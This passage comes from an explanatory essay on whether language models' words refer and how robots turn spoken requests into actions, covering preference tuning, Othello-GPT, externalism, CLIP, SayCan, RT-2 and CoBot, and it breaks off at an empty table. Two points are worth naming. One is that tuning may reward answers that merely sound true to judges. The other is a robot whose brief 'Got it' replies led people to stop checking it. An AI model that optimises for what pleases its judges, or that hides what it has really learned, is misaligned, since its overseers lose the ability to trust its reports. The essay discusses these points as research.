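Coelho Mollo and Millière find a better standard in preference tuning, a later stage of training in which people compare two answers and the model becomes more likely to give the one they preferred. They imagine judges who choose only by truthfulness. A common method, direct preference optimisation, reduces the loss

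$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{P(a)}{P_0(a)} - \beta\log\frac{P(b)}{P_0(b)}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $a$ is the preferred answer and $b$ the rejected one. $P$ is the probability the model now gives an answer, $P_0$ is the probability it gave before tuning, and $\beta$ sets how close the model has to stay to its starting point. At first both ratios are 1 and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. With $\beta = 1$, a model that doubles the probability of "Canberra" and halves that of "Sydney" lowers the loss to 0.22.

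No term in this formula stands for a city. The world affects the training only through the judges' choice of which answer to label $a$, and they chose "Canberra" because Canberra is the capital. The paper argues that such training favours internal states because they track the facts, which gives those states the function of tracking them. This is consistent with a model inventing things after tuning, since a state can fail at a function only if it has that function.

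The argument depends heavily on the judges. They can reward only what they believe, and they sometimes prefer an answer because it sounds confident. Training on such choices would favour states that track what judges like, and the frog's problem would return, now between what is true and what sounds true rather than between flies and bees. When judges look things up first, the facts help explain which states survive training. So the argument is more convincing for questions judges can look up, such as the names of capital cities, than for advice about marriage.

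### A board reconstructed from moves

More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that pretraining can sometimes be enough. There are many ways to write that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and a network can predict them more efficiently by representing that fact than by memorising every sentence. Training may therefore favour internal states that track the world, even though it scores only the network's predictions of tokens.

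Their example is Othello-GPT, a transformer that Li and colleagues trained in 2023 on transcripts of moves in the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a 64-square grid, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, so the legal moves depend on the whole board. The training data included neither the rules nor the board. Nanda and colleagues later found directions in the network's internal state that record whether each square is empty, holds a disc of the player about to move, or holds one of the opponent's. When they changed the record for a square from the opponent's disc to the current player's, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

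This is good evidence that the network has the information and uses it. The record developed because it helped predict legal moves, so on this theory its function is to track the board, and it can misrepresent the board.

It's less clear how far the example extends. An Othello transcript fixes the position of every disc, so anyone who knows the rules can reconstruct the board exactly, whereas a paragraph about a dog omits most facts about the dog. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that games are a special case and make their claim only for limited domains. Millière and Buckner report later research suggesting that, even within the game, Othello-GPT relies on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules that sometimes conflict. That counts against Othello-GPT having a single coherent model of the board, but it still tracks the board imperfectly, and frogs probably track flies no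 better.

### The same model without a past

If reference depends this much on a model's history, two identical models can differ in whether their words refer. Philosophers have long discussed a similar case in which lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce an exact duplicate of a person. Coelho Mollo and Millière's version is Swamp LLM, a model whose randomly set parameters happen to match those of a fully trained model. Swamp LLM would answer every question exactly as the trained model does, but Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that its states represent nothing, because no learning has fixed which of its answers count as mistakes. Even brief training would begin to change this.

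The verdict is less strange than it first sounds, since a perfect copy of a banknote isn't money either. But it implies that no test of what a model can pick out would be enough to settle whether its words refer. A swamp version of a vision-language model, an exact copy formed by chance, would find the thimble every time, yet by this verdict its words wouldn't refer.

Søgaard objects with a more ordinary case, in which a pretrained model is already so good at conversation that fine-tuning on human feedback leaves every parameter unchanged. If only feedback can give a model reference, the fine-tuned model's words refer and the original's don't, although the two models are identical. Copies of both could then spread across the internet, and only some of these identical files would contain a model whose words refer to anything. Søgaard thinks this is absurd. The objection targets the 2023 version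 of the paper and applies less to the 2025 version, which allows pretraining to supply some reference. But identical copies could still differ for any word that owes its reference to tuning alone. Anyone who accepts the verdict on Swamp LLM will presumably accept this too.

A different objection, from Grindrod (2024), is that it would be odd for a "relatively marginal procedure" like fine-tuning to decide whether a model's words are about anything, when fine-tuning isn't what makes these models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and having intrinsic meaning are separate matters. A simple animal can have states that represent things, while a complicated machine may have none. This answers the objection as Grindrod puts it, but some of the oddness remains, because a model uses "Paris" in much the same way before and after tuning, and it's hard to believe that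 tuning made the word a name.

### Does CLIP learn about dogs or about pictures of dogs?

CLIP learns only to match images with captions, and Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that this lets it refer to things in the world. They grant that its states carry information about the world, because people took the photographs and wrote the captions. But they see no clear pressure on CLIP to track anything beyond what the matching requires, and no standard of success other than the matching.

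They treat LLaVA differently because it contains a language model. If that model's words already refer, LLaVA inherits their reference. In their view, the mapping from the image encoder to the language model adds sensorimotor grounding but no further reference. They say much the same of SayCan, a robot system in which a language model splits a request into steps and receives no training on whether the robot succeeded. Images and bodies are therefore not sufficient for reference, and they aren't necessary either if preference tuning can make a text-only model's words refer.

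That conclusion follows from the theory, but the paper probably underestimates paired training. If efficient prediction leads Othello-GPT to track the board behind the moves, it should also favour states that track the scene behind a photograph and its caption, since the scene caused both and is the reason they go together. The argument is limited because matching requires so little. CLIP can usually find the right caption without working out who is chasing whom. But that suggests crude content, such as "dog" and "ball", more than it suggests no content.

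Captions also carry information from people who were there. Suppose somebody photographs a husky that looks like a wolf and captions it "our husky". A model that goes by general appearance will match the picture with captions about wolves, and training will correct it. The correct match is set by what the photographer called the animal, and the photographer had usually seen it. It therefore depends partly on the world as well as on the picture, although a mislabelled wolf would still teach the model the wrong thing.

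CLIP also has a version of the frog's problem. People write "dog" under drawings of dogs and photographs of china dogs, so a state that helps CLIP match images with text may have the function of detecting dogs or likenesses of dogs, rather than only dogs. Further training could separate the two. For example, a model that has to answer "Does it need feeding?" correctly needs to distinguish a dog from a china dog.

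Preference tuning with photographs could provide that training. A judge comparing two answers about a picture can check them by looking at it, without knowing the facts beforehand. The point about LLaVA applies only while the language model stays frozen. Models trained on images from the start develop their states for "dog" partly because those states help describe photographs of dogs. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge in a footnote that images may give more direct access than language to some properties, such as shapes.

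### Ants, Luke and Peano

Other philosophers think words can refer under much weaker conditions. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, ask us to imagine that ants leave a trail in the sand that happens to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and that Luke, a friend taking a logic class, texts us the same words. The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something false, because it was Kurt Gödel who proved this.

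Luke had never heard of Giuseppe Peano before reading that one mistaken sentence, but the message is still a false statement about Peano. If a name referred to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel and the message would be true. The name refers to Peano because Luke got it from people who got it from others, in a chain that leads back to Peano. This view is called externalism about reference, and Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed it in the 1970s.

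Putnam's examples extend this point to words for kinds of things. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them points at an elm and says "beech", they have made a mistake, so their word must already refer to beeches. On an imaginary Twin Earth, the rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. Even before anyone knows chemistry, "water" refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, although speakers in both places believe the same things about it.

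Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a text-only model isn't trained on form alone, because the strings in its training data have histories of use that connect them to things in the world, even if the model has no access to those histories. They don't claim to have proved that the model's words refer. That depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers in the right way, which may require some intention to use words as others do. Small children seem to have such an intention without being able to explain it, and ants don't. According to Millière and Buckner, Koch argues that a design built to reproduce patterns of use can take the place of this intention, while Pepp argues that mechanical repetition can pass on reference without any intention.

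The paper ends with a thought experiment about Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and knows the outside world only as text on a screen. When Izzy writes about Peano, most people would accept that the name refers to Peano. The example is a good reply to the view that isolation alone prevents reference, but it's less useful against the view that a model lacks the right sort of mind, since Izzy has a human one.

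On this view, pictures add nothing to the reference of words that people already use. Photographs might teach a model to tell elms from beeches, but its "elm" would have referred to elms anyway. Pictures matter more at the start of a chain, when somebody first picks out a thing. A text-only model can refer to a mug that a user has mentioned, but a model with a photograph of the table can be the first to mention the chipped saucer behind the mug.

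### "Here", "us" and "democracy"

In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy reply that the argument covers only a narrow class of words, mainly proper names and terms for natural kinds such as "water". A chain of uses for "democracy" leads back to concepts in people's heads rather than to an object. Words like "here" and "us" depend on who is speaking, where they are and whom they have in mind, so it's hard to say what place "here" refers to when a language model writes it.

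Baggio and Murphy's more basic objection, which goes back to the philosopher P. F. Strawson, is that only people refer, by using words. The marks in Luke's message are no different from the marks in the sand, but readers treat them differently because they suspect Luke meant something. People can refer because they have mental structures that connect language with the world, and Baggio and Murphy think language models have no such structures.

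That seems to leave machine-written text neither true nor false in itself, which they want to avoid. If a chatbot writes that Peano taught in Bologna, we should be able to call this false without asking how anyone interprets it. They argue that the text can be about Peano even though the chatbot can't refer to him. Similarly, a machine-written summary of physics papers is about electrons because a person who wrote the same words would be writing about electrons.

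The point about "here" and "democracy" fairly identifies a limit on what chains of use can explain. Their ant-trail example is less effective. They ask whether we could learn anything about reference from a model trained only on photographs of ant trails that happened to spell English sentences, however fluent it became, and they take the answer to be obvious. But Mandelkern and Linzen would also deny that such a model's words refer, because ant trails have no history of use, so the example supports their view at least as well.

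A camera would help with "here", because a model describing live video from a harbour wall has a place for the word to refer to, unlike a model given a folder of holiday photographs. Baggio and Murphy would presumably answer that having a location is not the same as having an intention, and that pictures help only if they lead to the missing mental structures.

### A new name for a chipped mug

A chain of past uses can't explain a name that nobody has used before. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, begin by defending the idea that a language model is a technology for passing on text, like a photocopier. If a page about Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, "Shakespeare" on the copies still refers to the poet. Its reference is derivative, because it depends on what the original author wrote. A program that prints single words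 at random from a library would also print words that refer, but if they happened to form a sentence, that sentence would not be meaningful. Lederman and Mahowald argue that new sentences from a language model can have derivative meaning, because the model combines words in ways that are sensitive to whether the original text made sense.

Reference is harder to explain for new names. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for them and state true facts under that name. It described "Marion Starlight", who sat on the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution, became increasingly paranoid and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, although presumably nobody had ever called him that.

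They look for a human intention that might explain why the name refers to Robespierre and find none that covers every case. Preference tuning is an unlikely source, because they expect that models without it could do the task about as well. The user's intention won't always explain the reference either, since the same prompt could come from a random text generator. The simplest explanation is that the model intends the name to stand for Robespierre. According to interpretationism, a theory in the philosophy of mind, a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Anyone who gives that theory some credence should therefore take the example as some evidence that the model has intentions.

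But it isn't certain that the name refers to Robespierre. Louis de Saint-Just sat on the same committee and died on the same day, and Luke's case was supposed to show that a description doesn't settle whom a name refers to. Something else must settle it, perhaps the fact that GPT-4 would answer "Robespierre" if asked. In a second test, which doesn't require guessing whom a name refers to, the model draws a picture out of typed characters, names its parts and then describes the picture using those names. Lederman and Mahowald expected models to be able to do this but hadn't established how reliably.

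They note that much of their argument extends to models with visual input, and photographs would make a better test. A tester could show a model a photograph of six mugs, ask it to name each one, then show it a photograph of the same mugs rearranged and ask it to draw a box around the one it called Boris. No text contains the answer, and the tester can see whether the box is around the right mug. A model that kept choosing correctly over many photographs would have names for particular things that no person had named. People could still dispute whether the names were the model's own, since the idea of naming the mugs came from the tester.

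### Søgaard's five positions

Søgaard sorts the participants in this debate by what they credit a model with.

| Position | Held by |
|---|---|
| Syntax only | Bender and Koller |
| Inferential semantics, but no reference | Piantadosi and Hill; Baggio and Murphy |
| Inferential semantics, and reference because the model's internal structure matches that of the world | Søgaard, in earlier work |
| Inferential semantics, and reference because its words belong to chains of human use | Mandelkern and Linzen; Lederman and Mahowald |
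| Inferential semantics, and reference only for chatbots trained on human feedback | Coelho Mollo and Millière |

Bender and Koller hold that images paired with text could give a model a start on meaning. Piantadosi and Hill hold that images would fill in part of a word's conceptual role, such as what a coconut looks like. Images matter most to those who base reference on matching structure, because on that view a model's words need something to match.

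Søgaard separates weak reference, which connects words with some representation of the world, from strong reference, which connects them with the world itself. A word matched with image vectors has weak reference, which is all Søgaard claims to have evidence for. This may be less of a limitation than it seems, since people generally have access to the world through representations too. But Coelho Mollo and Millière would ask what the image vectors represent. If they represent dogs, a word linked to them could inherit that connection to dogs, but if they represent only patterns of pixels, the word is connected only to the picture.

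Søgaard takes a sixth position, which combines matching structure with chains of use. Colour words seem to depend more on structure, and proper names more on chains. Søgaard doubts that chains are enough because they ignore what a model has learned. Suppose two models train on the same text, including the sentence "Benny slams the door". Given "Benny slams the", both predict "door", but one relies on "slams" and the other on "Benny". Their words have the same history, yet the model that relies on "slams" seems to understand the sentence better. An externalist could reply that Luke understands very little about Peano and still refers to him.

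### Can a word refer more or less?

These positions mostly treat reference as something a word either has or lacks. In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) objects to the underlying idea that a single hook attaches a word to a thing. People can't look for such hooks inside one another's heads, so they judge whether somebody is referring to Paris by what that person can do with the word, such as answering questions about the city, accepting corrections and not confusing it with Paris, Texas. Rhee calls this organised set of abilities a referential profile. Human profiles draw on sight, memory, feeling and what other people say. A text-trained model can inherit only the parts that have left traces in language, and Rhee calls the result derivative reference.

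Rhee cites Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet as evidence that models have something like profiles. Researchers found a feature in the model's internal state associated with the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they strengthened it, the model's answers shifted towards the bridge. So the model has a state for the whole name, not just for the separate words "Golden", "Gate" and "Bridge", and that state affects what it writes.

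On this view, reference is in effect a matter of degree, because a profile can be fuller or thinner, and images would add to it. CVCL, the model trained on one child's recordings, can recognise some balls but do hardly anything else with the word "ball". A text-only model can discuss the rules of tennis but can't find the ball in a photograph. A vision-language model can do some of both, so its profile is fuller than either's.

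It's less clear that a fuller profile makes a word refer more fully. Luke's profile for "Peano" contains one false sentence, but the name still fully refers to Peano. A speaker blind from birth has never seen Paris but refers to it as well as anyone. Profiles may therefore measure how well somebody can use a word that already refers. If so, photographs of Paris would help a model recognise the city and answer more questions about it, but they wouldn't change what "Paris" refers to.

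## How do robots turn a spoken request into an action?

Someone who says "Lights!" in a dark room wants them on, and someone who says it in a lit room probably wants them off. Roy, Hsiao and colleagues use this example in *Ripley, Hand Me the Cup!* to show how much speakers rely on the situation to make their meaning clear. A machine that controls the lights only has to detect whether the room is lit to respond correctly, but a robot asked for a cup needs much more information. It has to identify the words, work out what the speaker wants done, find the right cup and move its arm without knocking anything over.

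Early designs handled these steps with separate components, which engineers built or trained one at a time. Many of the newest robots use a single network that takes in words and camera images and produces movements.

### Words as small programs

In the early 2000s, Deb Roy's group at the MIT Media Lab built Ripley, a robot arm with seven joints, ending in a gripper with a camera on either side. The group defined each verb as a short program that alternated checks with movements. The program for "pick up" went as follows:

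1. Check that the object is in view.
2. Reach forward until the object looms large in the cameras.
3. Close the gripper until its touch sensors respond.
4. Pull back.

If a check failed, Ripley repeated the last movement once and then gave up.

Ripley used similar programs for adjectives. "Heavy" meant a range of forces in its joints during lifting, and "green" meant a range of colours that its cameras measured while pointing at an object. If someone asked for "the heavy one" before Ripley had lifted the objects, it lifted them to find out which one was heavy. This resembles Harnad's proposal of names attached to detectors, except that each definition includes the movements that operate the detector.

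Given the command "Pick up the large green cup to the left of the blue plate", Ripley's software first collected everything shaped like a cup, then sorted the cups by greenness and by size. It did the same for blue plates. Next it looked for the cup and plate that best fitted "to the left of", and ran the "pick up" program on that cup. To interpret "my left" and "your left", it used a three-dimensional model of the table to calculate how the scene looked from the speaker's position or the robot's.

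If several red objects matched a request, Ripley asked "which red one?" and combined the answer with the original words. If that still left more than one candidate, it chose the best match.

Roy and colleagues wrote most of this vocabulary by hand, so a programmer had to add each new verb. Ripley learned only the ranges for words like "heavy" and "green" from examples.

### Matching a command to a building

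Later systems learned more of the connection between words and things from examples. Kollar (2011), in *Learning to Understand Spatial Language for Robotic Navigation and Mobile Manipulation*, describes one called Generalized Grounding Graphs, which could handle commands to a robotic forklift such as "Put the tire pallet on the truck." The robot has to find an object $\gamma_1$ for "the tire pallet", an object $\gamma_2$ for "the truck", a place $\gamma_3$ for "on the truck" and an action $\gamma_4$ for the whole command. It looks for the combination with the highest value of

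$$f(\text{the tire pallet}, \gamma_1)\; f(\text{the truck}, \gamma_2)\; f(\text{on}, \gamma_3, \gamma_2)\; f(\text{put}, \gamma_4, \gamma_1, \gamma_3).$$

Each factor measures how well some of the words fit some of the things. The system learns these measures from commands that people have matched with actions. The command's grammar determines which factors the system multiplies together, so what it learns about "on" from commands about trucks also helps it with commands about shelves.

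If somebody asked for a computer and the robot had never detected one, it searched near objects it had detected. It favoured objects that people often mention alongside computers in the captions of online photographs.

CoBot, a wheeled robot at Carnegie Mellon University, learned the names of places by asking. In Kollar, Perera and colleagues' *Learning Environmental Knowledge from Task-Based Human-Robot Dialog*, the model combines three uncertain steps,

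$$p(\Gamma, P, S \mid K) = p(\Gamma \mid P, K)\; p(P \mid S)\; p(S),$$

where $S$ is the words the person said, $P$ is their division into actions, people and places, $\Gamma$ is the things they refer to, and $K$ is the robot's record of earlier conversations. One command went through the steps like this.

1. A person said "Go to Christina's office." The speech recogniser returned three guesses: "go to Christina's office", "go to Kristina's office" and "goto christina office".
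2. The parser labelled "go to" as an action, "Christina" as a person and "office" as a location. In the third guess, it labelled "christina office" as a single location.
3. The robot looked up these phrases in its record. It had entries for "go to" and "goto", but none for the person or the place.
4. It asked for the room number. The person answered "7008" and confirmed it.
5. The robot set off and updated its record with the phrases from all three guesses.

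| Phrase | What it refers to | Count before | Count after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "go to" | Travelling to a place | 2 | 4 |
| "goto" | Travelling to a place | 1 | 2 |
| "Christina" | Room 7008 | 0 | 1 |
| "Kristina" | Room 7008 | 0 | 1 |
| "office" | Room 7008 | 0 | 2 |
| "christina office" | Room 7008 | 0 | 1 |

Keeping the misspellings is sensible, because the recogniser will probably make the same mistakes again. To score a room for a later command, the model adds up the room's counts for the phrases in the command and divides by the room's total. "Christina" and "office" have 3 of the 5 counts for room 7008, which gives 0.6. "Tom's office" would still give that room 0.4, because "office" matches, and rooms with no entries would score 0. The robot would then presumably offer to take Tom's visitor to Christina's office, but it always asks for confirmation before it moves, so the visitor could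 say no.

Nine people who had no training with CoBot each asked it to go to six places, and it started with an empty record. It needed half as many questions as a simpler version that always asked for both the action and the destination. It learned the verbs quickly because people used only "go to", "bring me" and "take me". It took longer to learn place names because people referred to the same place in many ways. CoBot did not need fewer questions about places than the simpler version until the seventh person had used it.

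### What visitors said to robots

A robot can deal more easily with nine people who have a map and a task than with whoever comes through the door. Researchers installed a robot receptionist called Valerie in the entrance of a Carnegie Mellon building, where it gave directions and weather forecasts and had an invented personality. Gockley, Bruce and colleagues (2005) report in *Designing Robots for Long-Term Social Interaction* that many people continued to use it daily over a nine-month period.

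A later character, Tank, had a face on a screen, and visitors typed to it. Lee, Kiesler and Forlizzi (2010), in *Receptionist or Information Kiosk*, analysed 1,180 of its conversations, which lasted 55 seconds on average. Half began with a greeting. Of the visitors who went on to have a conversation, over a third asked where to find a place, person or event, and a slightly larger share asked about Tank itself, including its family and girlfriend. Nearly one in five of those who didn't greet Tank typed only insults or nonsense.

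Tank chose its replies by matching the visitor's words against stored patterns, so it often failed on ordinary remarks. One visitor got directions to the women's room and typed "you are so good", and Tank asked the visitor to rephrase. It accepted "you look great" and "bye", but not "we are leaving" or "have a good night".

Microsoft's Directions Robot, a small humanoid opposite the lifts on an office floor, answered spoken questions about directions. *Directions Robot*, by Bohus, Saw and Horvitz, covers two weeks of its conversations. In the second week, visitors asked it 154 questions about directions, and it had answered 83% correctly by the end of the conversation, sometimes after several repetitions. Many people were only testing it. Among visitors who seemed to need directions, it was right every time, but there were only about 30 such conversations.

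In about a fifth of conversations, people said something the robot couldn't handle, such as "You're cute" or "Where can I eat?" At best the robot replied "Pardon me?", and at worst it treated the remark as a request for directions.

The robot also had trouble telling who was talking to it. In the first week, 18% of its conversations started by mistake, mostly because somebody had passed close to the table. The researchers then trained a model to recognise when people were standing in conversation with the robot. Mistaken starts fell to 6%, but the share of conversations it wrongly cut short rose from 8% to 22%. In some of these, visitors had turned to a friend or were laughing. In others, they had looked where the robot was pointing, which the software could mistake for leaving.

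### A language model proposes, the robot scores

The Directions Robot couldn't answer "Where can I eat?" because nobody had programmed a link between eating and the cafeteria. Language models learn many such links from text, but a model trained only on text may produce steps that a particular robot can't carry out.

SayCan, which Ahn and colleagues at Google built in 2022, addresses this by giving each possible step two scores. For an instruction $i$ and a situation $s$, the robot chooses the step $a$ that maximises

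$$P(a \text{ is a useful next step} \mid i) \times P(a \text{ succeeds} \mid s).$$

The language model supplies the first probability by calculating how likely a description of the step is to come next in the text. A separate model, trained on the robot's own attempts, supplies the second by estimating how often each skill works in a given situation. Suppose someone has spilled coffee and asks for help, and no sponge is in sight. With made-up scores, the choice might look like this.

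| Step | Useful | Succeeds now | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pick up the sponge" | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| "Find a sponge" | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| "Go to the table" | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

The robot looks for a sponge. It then adds that step to the text and scores the possible next steps again. Picking up the sponge should now score highest. In a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a suitable sequence of steps for 84% of requests and completed 74%.

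Each skill still needed its own training. The language model never received the camera images, and its only information about the kitchen came from the scores.

### Movements as tokens

RT-2, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, removed the list of skills. Its developers further trained vision-language models on a mixture of web data and recordings of people operating robots. They wrote each movement as a short string of whole numbers that specify how far to move and turn the gripper, how far to open it and whether to stop. This allowed them to keep training by next-token prediction, with the model predicting the numbers from an image and an instruction.

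RT-2 lets a robot use links between words and pictures that the model had already learned from the web. When told to fetch a drink for someone tired, a version of RT-2 could choose an energy drink. RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time in situations that the robot recordings didn't cover, compared with 32% for its predecessor, RT-1. It learned no new kinds of movement from the web, but it could use the movements in the recordings in new situations.

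Developers call such systems vision-language-action models. In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) extended its humanoid control from table-top tasks with the upper body to tasks that use the whole body. In November it introduced a new model, which Parada, in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), describes as the company's most capable of this type. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that tests covered more than 200 tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquid with a pipette. Success rates were 30% to 100% higher than the earlier baseline, depending on the task.

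On working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed. It succeeded 96% of the time, though 凤凰网 notes that the company didn't disclose the number of trials. One model kept track of the overall job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands, so planning and movement were still separate. The handling is impressive, but sorting brackets is one fixed job, so the result is weak evidence of how well a robot copes with requests from strangers.

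A robot also has to recognise requests it should refuse. With the November model, Google DeepMind released a test of several hundred harmful instructions that resemble normal ones. Gemini 4 Argon, a general model, resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for the company's earlier robot-planning model.

### When a person sees a cup and the robot sees a square

A robot may parse a request correctly and still have trouble because its vision system represents the scene differently from how the person sees it. In *Collaborative Language Grounding Toward Situated Human-Robot Dialogue*, Chai, Fang and colleagues (2016) began by studying how two people handle such a mismatch. One person saw a picture of some objects. The other saw a crude version of the picture, produced by a simple vision program, and had to learn the objects' names from the first person.

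In one conversation, the first person mentioned a blue cup in the corner, but the partner saw only a blue square there. The first person accepted "square" and went on to describe the yellow pepper underneath. Although they never settled what the blue object was, they agreed on which object they meant and could use it to find the next one.

Chai and colleagues gave robots a similar method. The software builds one graph of the conversation, with a node for each thing people mention and links for relations such as "under". It builds another graph of what the cameras detect, then looks for the best overall match between the two. A pepper that the vision software has labelled an apple can still match "the yellow pepper" if it is yellowish and is where the speaker said it was. When the vision software misrecognised 85% of the objects, this method still found the right referent for 66% of the misrecognised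 ones.

Describing objects to people is just as hard for the robot. When the software had a perfect record of the scene, people found the object from one short description 84% of the time. With realistic errors in its vision, that fell to about 45%. The researchers then had the software guide people to the object in stages, such as "under the pepper" and then "there is a group of three objects", and wait for a reply after each one. This raised the success rate to 69%.

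In another experiment, people taught a robot the names of objects. One version of the robot only accepted or rejected what they said, with replies like "Got it". The other also described what it had detected, for example "I see something there, it is an orange bottle." People more often believed that the robot had learned all the names when it gave the short replies. But with poor vision, the robot learned more names when it described what it detected. Replies like "Got it" can therefore mislead people into no longer checking what the robot has learned.

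More recent work uses language models to interpret corrections. Stoyanchev, Farag and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Language Understanding in Human-Robot Dialogue with LLMs*, collected 484 typed instructions to a robot in a simulated home, including some that interrupt it halfway through a task. In one case, the robot had picked up an egg and was taking it to the counter when the user typed "actually take it to the pot". The model correctly identified "it" as the egg, but the first step of its new plan was to pick up the egg, which the robot was already holding.

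With five similar examples in the prompt, GPT-5 mini produced exactly the right sequence of actions for 67% of instructions, and a small Qwen model did so for 59%. Interruptions were harder. With ten examples, GPT-5 mini was right on 74% of new commands that followed a completed task, 50% of interruptions after a successful step and 42% of instructions after a failed step. The last two figures are each based on fewer than 40 instructions, and some workable alternative plans may have been marked wrong.

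Part of the difficulty was writing out the new plan rather than working out what the user wanted. In the main test, the models could write "continue" in place of the remaining steps. When they had to write out every step, GPT-5 mini's score on interruptions after a successful step fell from 50% to 24%. Stoyanchev and colleagues chose small models because they respond quickly, so larger ones may well do better.

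### What action adds to captions

When CoBot offers to go to room 7008, the person answers yes or no, and the robot updates its record only after a yes. The answer shows whether the robot understood the words correctly, which is feedback that contrastive training on captions doesn't provide.

A robot can also test its beliefs by acting. Roy (2005), in *Semiotic Schemas*, argues that a robot's belief about a cup is grounded only if the cup caused the belief and the belief supports predictions about what will happen if the robot acts. If the robot reaches for the cup and its touch sensors register nothing, something in the belief was wrong. A model that learns from a fixed collection of photographs can't check its predictions this way. But even a robot that touches a cup can learn whether it was the one the speaker wanted only from the speaker's reaction.

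The speaker's reaction can also reveal a purpose that the words leave out. In Roy's example, a customer tells a waiter, "This coffee is cold!" A robot waiter that measured the temperature and agreed would have identified the right coffee and property but missed that the customer wanted hot coffee. It would learn this from the customer's face or next remark.

Watching the result can help people teach as well. Chai and colleagues had people teach a robot arm verbs such as "stack" by combining simple movements. The arm stored the result each verb should achieve, which for "stack" was one block on top of another with the gripper open, so it could plan different movements when the blocks were elsewhere. Teachers who gave one instruction at a time and watched what the arm did took longer than those who gave all the instructions at once. But the robots they taught completed more tasks in new situations,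 because these teachers could correct a misunderstanding as soon as it appeared.

Training on recorded demonstrations, as with RT-2, provides this feedback only indirectly. The person operating the robot interpreted the instruction, so the recording pairs the words with one way of carrying them out. Recordings are more informative than most captions because they show what somebody did in response to a request. But the training loss measures only how closely the model's movements match the recorded ones, and doesn't include any reaction from the person who made the request.

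Even a direct "no" can be hard to learn from. If CoBot offers to go to the wrong room, an engineer can check whether it misheard the name, mislabelled the phrase or had the wrong room on record. A network that maps words and images directly to movements has no separate steps to check, so a "no" could mean that it picked the wrong cup, misinterpreted the request or missed with its hand.

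## Would a robot at a building entrance that always acts correctly understand what it is told?

A hypothetical robot at the entrance of an office building controls the door, the heating and the lift. When a visitor comes in from the snow and says "It's freezing in here", the robot closes the door. When another visitor, carrying a large box, says "I've only got two hands", it holds the door open. It never misjudges what somebody wants all winter. The receptionist robots that researchers have installed did much worse, but imagining one that makes no mistakes lets us ask whether acting correctly is all there is to understanding.

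Neither visitor mentioned the door. The robot can't go by the words alone either, because "It's freezing in here" is more likely to be a request for heating if the door is already closed. It needs a rule that takes an expression $e$ and a situation $x$ and returns the speaker's intent $i$:

$$f(e, x) = i.$$

Bender and Koller define understanding as retrieving the intent behind an expression, so by their definition the robot seems to have understood every visitor. Many people would want to know how it chose the right actions before they agreed.

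### Mapping, reliability and representation

Moore distinguishes three views of what it is to understand human language.

- **Understanding-as-mapping** treats understanding as an absolute mapping between form and meaning. People who hold this view often imply that humans have special access to meaning. Moore counts Searle and Bender and Koller among those who see a strict barrier between people and machines.
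- **Understanding-as-reliability** treats it as a matter of whether one agent can expect another to respond in a certain way. What goes on inside doesn't matter. In the extreme case, a very large lookup table would do, which is a list that pairs every possible sequence of inputs with a sensible output.
- **Understanding-as-representation** is Moore's own view. An agent understands if the words produce an internal representation in it that is similar enough to the one the speaker intended.

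The names are slightly confusing here because the entrance robot maps utterances to intents, but its record of correct behaviour is evidence of what Moore calls reliability. On the mapping view, no amount of such behaviour would be enough for understanding.

Moore argues that the first view gives neither a necessary nor a sufficient condition for understanding. The view assumes that the meanings of words are separate from how people use them, which Moore rejects. The argument is brief and probably won't persuade anyone who thinks the octopus lacks something that more practice with words can't supply.

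Moore thinks reliability is necessary for understanding but may not be sufficient. Moore imagines Alisha texting "I'm unhappy" to Bowen, who replies "Why aren't you happy?" Alisha doesn't need to look inside Bowen's head, because people assume that other people represent things much as they do. A simple chatbot could produce the same reply by rearranging her words, but nobody is entitled to assume that a chatbot represents things as people do. Even a person can blurt out the right answer without thinking, and Moore wouldn't count this as understanding.

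According to Moore, having the right representation is sufficient for understanding. A thermostat also represents the temperature, but its representation does not resemble a person's.

If the right representation guarantees understanding, and understanding requires reliability, then the right representation must guarantee reliability, which isn't obviously true. Chen, Grimm and colleagues point out in *Machine understanding* (2026) that we might hesitate to say someone understands Newton's law of gravitation if they commonly misapply it, even if a scan showed that their brain represented the law. Moore's view is more plausible if having a representation includes using it.

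Moore is concerned with human understanding, so the view also leaves open whether a robot understands if it represents the entrance hall very differently from a person but still uses that representation well. Such a robot wouldn't meet Moore's sufficient condition, but it might understand in some other way.

### Three robots with the same record

Suppose three robots have worked at similar entrances all winter, and none has made a mistake.

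The first robot uses a lookup table. Its engineers listed everything visitors said to a human porter over several winters, together with the state of the hall and what the porter did. The robot finds the matching line and copies the action. The second robot uses a neural network, trained on recordings of the same porter, that turns words and camera images into movements. The third has a model of the building and its visitors. It keeps track of which doors are open, how cold it is on either side of them and what each person in the hall probably wants, and it uses this to predict the effects of its actions.

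Their records can't tell them apart, but three unusual events might.

| Event | Lookup table | Trained network | Model of building and visitors |
|---|---|---|---|
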